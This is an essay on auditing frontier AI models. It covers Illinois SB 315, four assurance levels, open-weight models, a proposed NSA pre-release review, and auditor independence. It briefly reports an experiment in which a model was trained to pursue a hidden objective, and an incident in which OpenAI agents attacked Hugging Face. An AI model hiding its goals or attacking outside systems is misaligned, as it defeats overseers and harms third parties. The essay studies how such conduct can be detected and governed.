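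The text could still support a more ambitious audit. The section under audit also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. If a developer announces that its model can't help anyone build a weapon, an auditor checking compliance with the whole section could ask what evidence made that statement reasonable. This would come close to the duty of substantiation in advertising law. Developers will probably resist this reading, and auditors have some reason not to press it if they want to be rehired.

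A dispute over the phrase could end up before an Illinois judge, with experts testifying for both sides. Illinois's rules of evidence admit testimony based on a new scientific method only if the method has gained general acceptance in its field. The Attorney General's expert might be unable to present a much better jailbreak test than the developer's because it was invented only four months earlier. A court is independent and can order people to hand over documents, but it may be the slowest of the four decision-makers to accept new methods.

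### Four levels of assurance

An audit would be more informative if readers knew how thoroughly the auditor had investigated. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. Each level includes all the access an auditor has at the level below.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
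|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks | Several versions of the system through its API (the interface other software uses), with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals, samples of training logs and data, full safety cases, and staff from several departments | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The internals of every model, detailed computing records, and any process or decision the auditor asks about | Possibly early 2027 |
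| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering, the hardware itself, and premises inspected at short notice | Possibly late 2027 |

AAL-1 auditors run their own tests for dangerous abilities and try some attacks, but mostly accept the company's statements without checking them. They could truthfully report that three weeks of testing found no sign that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. They wouldn't know whether the company had a stronger, undisclosed model, or whether a more skilled team would have got this one to do more.

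At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's tests, compare its written procedures with what staff say happens, and confirm that customers get the same model the auditors examined. This should expose a company that reports only its favourable results, although a sample can miss some misreported tests. If a company ran 60 tests and misreported three, an auditor who reran ten at random would have about a 43% chance of picking at least one of the three. Rerunning 30 would raise the chance to about 88%.

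Under AAL-3, a lead auditor would follow the company for years, watch managers make decisions about training and release, and study the models' internals. This would give auditors much of the access they lack in what Seth and Sankarapu call the audit gap. Certificates would lapse when something important changed.

AAL-4 is designed for the possibility that the company is lying. Several teams that share no tools or suppliers would check one another's conclusions, and insiders could earn bounties for revealing computing power the company hadn't declared. Brundage and colleagues compare this to verifying a treaty.

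They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They concede that the two highest levels aren't yet feasible, and the dates they give depend on large investments starting soon. Some of them work for organisations that assess AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could get more work if auditing expands. But assessors are also well placed to know how little they can currently see.

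SB 315 doesn't specify an assurance level. An auditor could apparently comply without testing a model, which falls short of AAL-1, but would examine internal controls throughout the company, which is closer to AAL-2. Readers of the published summary may struggle to tell which kind of confidence it justifies. Illinois could help them by requiring auditors to state what they could not have detected.

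### Open weights and private records

Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best, so the leading open-weight models, which lag by four to seven months, qualify. SB 315 also covers them, because its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to copy and modify. But the AALs describe access that a company grants, and a company that publishes its weights has already given everyone some of that access.

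Anyone with enough hardware has access to the released model's internals, which an auditor of a hosted model would get only at AAL-3. Outsiders can remove the safeguards, retrain a copy and repeat any test whose details the developer has published. They can't see the training logs, the earlier versions, the unpublished tests that went badly, or how managers decided to release the model. A researcher could therefore know more about the model than an AAL-3 auditor would need to, but less about the company than an AAL-1 auditor learns in three weeks.

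An experiment that Anthropic published in 2025 suggests that the private records matter. Its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only use the model through an API, and it failed. The evidence is limited, because the experiment tested only one planted objective with four teams. It also doesn't show how well a team would have done with the weights but not the training data, which is the situation of most people who download an open-weight model.

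Claims that a model lacks certain knowledge also depend on its training data. The Arc Institute published Evo 2's data along with its weights, so outsiders can check that it excluded the viruses it said it did. Few developers of large language models do the same. OpenAI reported halving some of gpt-oss's biology datasets, but readers could not check this.

The AALs could still be useful for open-weight developers if auditors reported two results, one for the model and one for the company. A developer might score highly on the model result just by publishing the weights. The company audit would need access to private records and would have to happen before release. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them fail, which is more useful for a hosted model than for published weights.

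AAL-2's check that customers get the audited model also works differently for downloaded models. File hashes like those DoorDash checks can verify the download, but they don't cover changes a company like Cursor makes to the model afterwards.

### Review by the government

Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, thinks private testers can't replace the government because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. He and Rep. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers of covered models to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access before release and again after substantial changes. Developers would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans.

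The NSA would have 30 days, extendable once by another 30, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* quotes Gottheimer as saying the aim isn't to stop AI.

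This would give one judge both access and the power to refuse, which neither Illinois nor the White House's voluntary scheme does. The NSA also knows a great deal about hacking but is a less obvious choice to judge a biology trial. The agency's reasons would probably stay secret, so a rejected developer might not learn which part of the evidence was too weak.

The bill's most important detail may be that a developer could release its model if the government runs out of time. Similarly, a 1938 American law let a company sell a new drug after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, which turned out to cause severe birth defects. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept it off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. In 1962 Congress required the FDA's approval before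 any new drug went on sale.

Release by default is a tolerable compromise for a hosted model, since the company could still add a safeguard if the NSA finished late. It makes less sense for an open-weight model, because no one could recall weights released after a missed deadline. But a rule with no deadline would let an understaffed agency block a company indefinitely by doing nothing.

#### The existing testing centre

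Staffing is a concern, judging by the centre that already tests models for the government. Fortune (2026) reports that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. In June, officials told it to stop issuing public reports while agencies carried out the president's executive order, though its internal work continued, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

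The Associated Press reported that the centre still had no permanent director in November. The government had hired one in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials said staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will let politics influence the findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

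NIST describes its *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, formerly CAISI, as industry's main point of contact for testing and joint research. That role depends on companies' cooperation, which may be hard to keep if the same staff also have to reject those companies' models.

A draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Congress would still have to appropriate the money. ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026) reports that private verification organisations, overseen by the Commerce Department, would audit developers' frameworks. The draft would also override state laws on AI models for three years, so if Congress passed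 it before 2028, Illinois might never receive its first audit.

Illinois funds its own officials' work more simply, by charging each large developer a share of what the law costs to administer. Drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews since 1992, and a federal testing centre could be funded the same way.

### Who pays the examiner

METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 used about $400,000 in credits that OpenAI donated. METR doesn't appear to have softened its findings, since it reported that about 700 agents joined the attack. But an investigator that relies on a company for credits, records and permission can't easily start another investigation without the company's cooperation. CAISI would have struggled to fund the work itself, because $400,000 is 4% of its annual budget.

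Pollution auditing provides good evidence that how auditors are paid affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Duflo and three other economists ran an experiment in which some factories had auditors assigned at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

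A state could assign AI auditors and pool their fees without much difficulty. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because a second team of human attackers will get different results from the first even if both are honest. The measurements would be easiest to repeat for open-weight models, since checkers could use the same weights without the developer's permission.

SB 315's ban on financial interests clearly rules out an auditor that owns shares in the developer, but it may not rule out one that also sells the developer other services. That was a problem at Enron, an energy company that paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. After Enron collapsed, Congress restricted such work and created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies.

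Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They would also require auditors to disclose their financial ties, set standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and make people wait before moving between auditors and developers.

In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised outside evaluators desks, badges and company laptops, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar commitment. Evaluators who work in the building could learn far more than an Illinois auditor who reads documents under supervision. However, the Associated Press points out that the companies can still limit what these evaluators see or end the arrangement. A statute could preserve this access and bar companies from removing the evaluators.

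### When the review becomes paperwork

An independent reviewer with a contract and full access can still miss a problem. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence, and QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser.

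Charles Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review (2009) found that the Nimrod aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise. The aircraft had flown for about 30 years, so everyone involved assumed it was safe and set out to document that instead of looking for danger. BAE left more than 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and the ministry didn't notice. QinetiQ supported the work without reading it properly. A careful review would have found the design flaws that probably caused the fire.

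An AI audit could fail in the same way. An auditor might fill in every item that SB 315 requires, from the list of personnel to the lead auditor's signature, for a model that everyone assumes is safe because last year's version caused no trouble. Annual deadlines and a fixed report format make this kind of failure more likely.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", make them short, and have people who knew the aircraft write them. Buhl and colleagues address the same complacency by presuming that a system is unsafe. The law could help by providing for a second team, paid to argue the other side. This team would get the developer's evidence and a fee for every serious flaw it found.

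The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an advocacy group, also thinks outside review is worthwhile but hard to do well. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), CDT expects outsiders to reduce conflicts of interest and bring a wider range of expertise, and a companion article sets out eight conditions for making such assessments effective. CDT describes difficulties that independence alone won't solve: evaluations often don't measure what assessors want them to, nobody can foresee every use of a system, and experts disagree about which risks matter most.

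Regulators could at least test auditors' competence before relying on them. American medical laboratories must analyse test samples whose contents the sender already knows. A state could give applicants a model with a planted weakness, as Anthropic did with its four teams, and accredit those who find it. The state would need new weaknesses every year, and passing would show only that an auditor can find the kinds of fault someone thought to plant.
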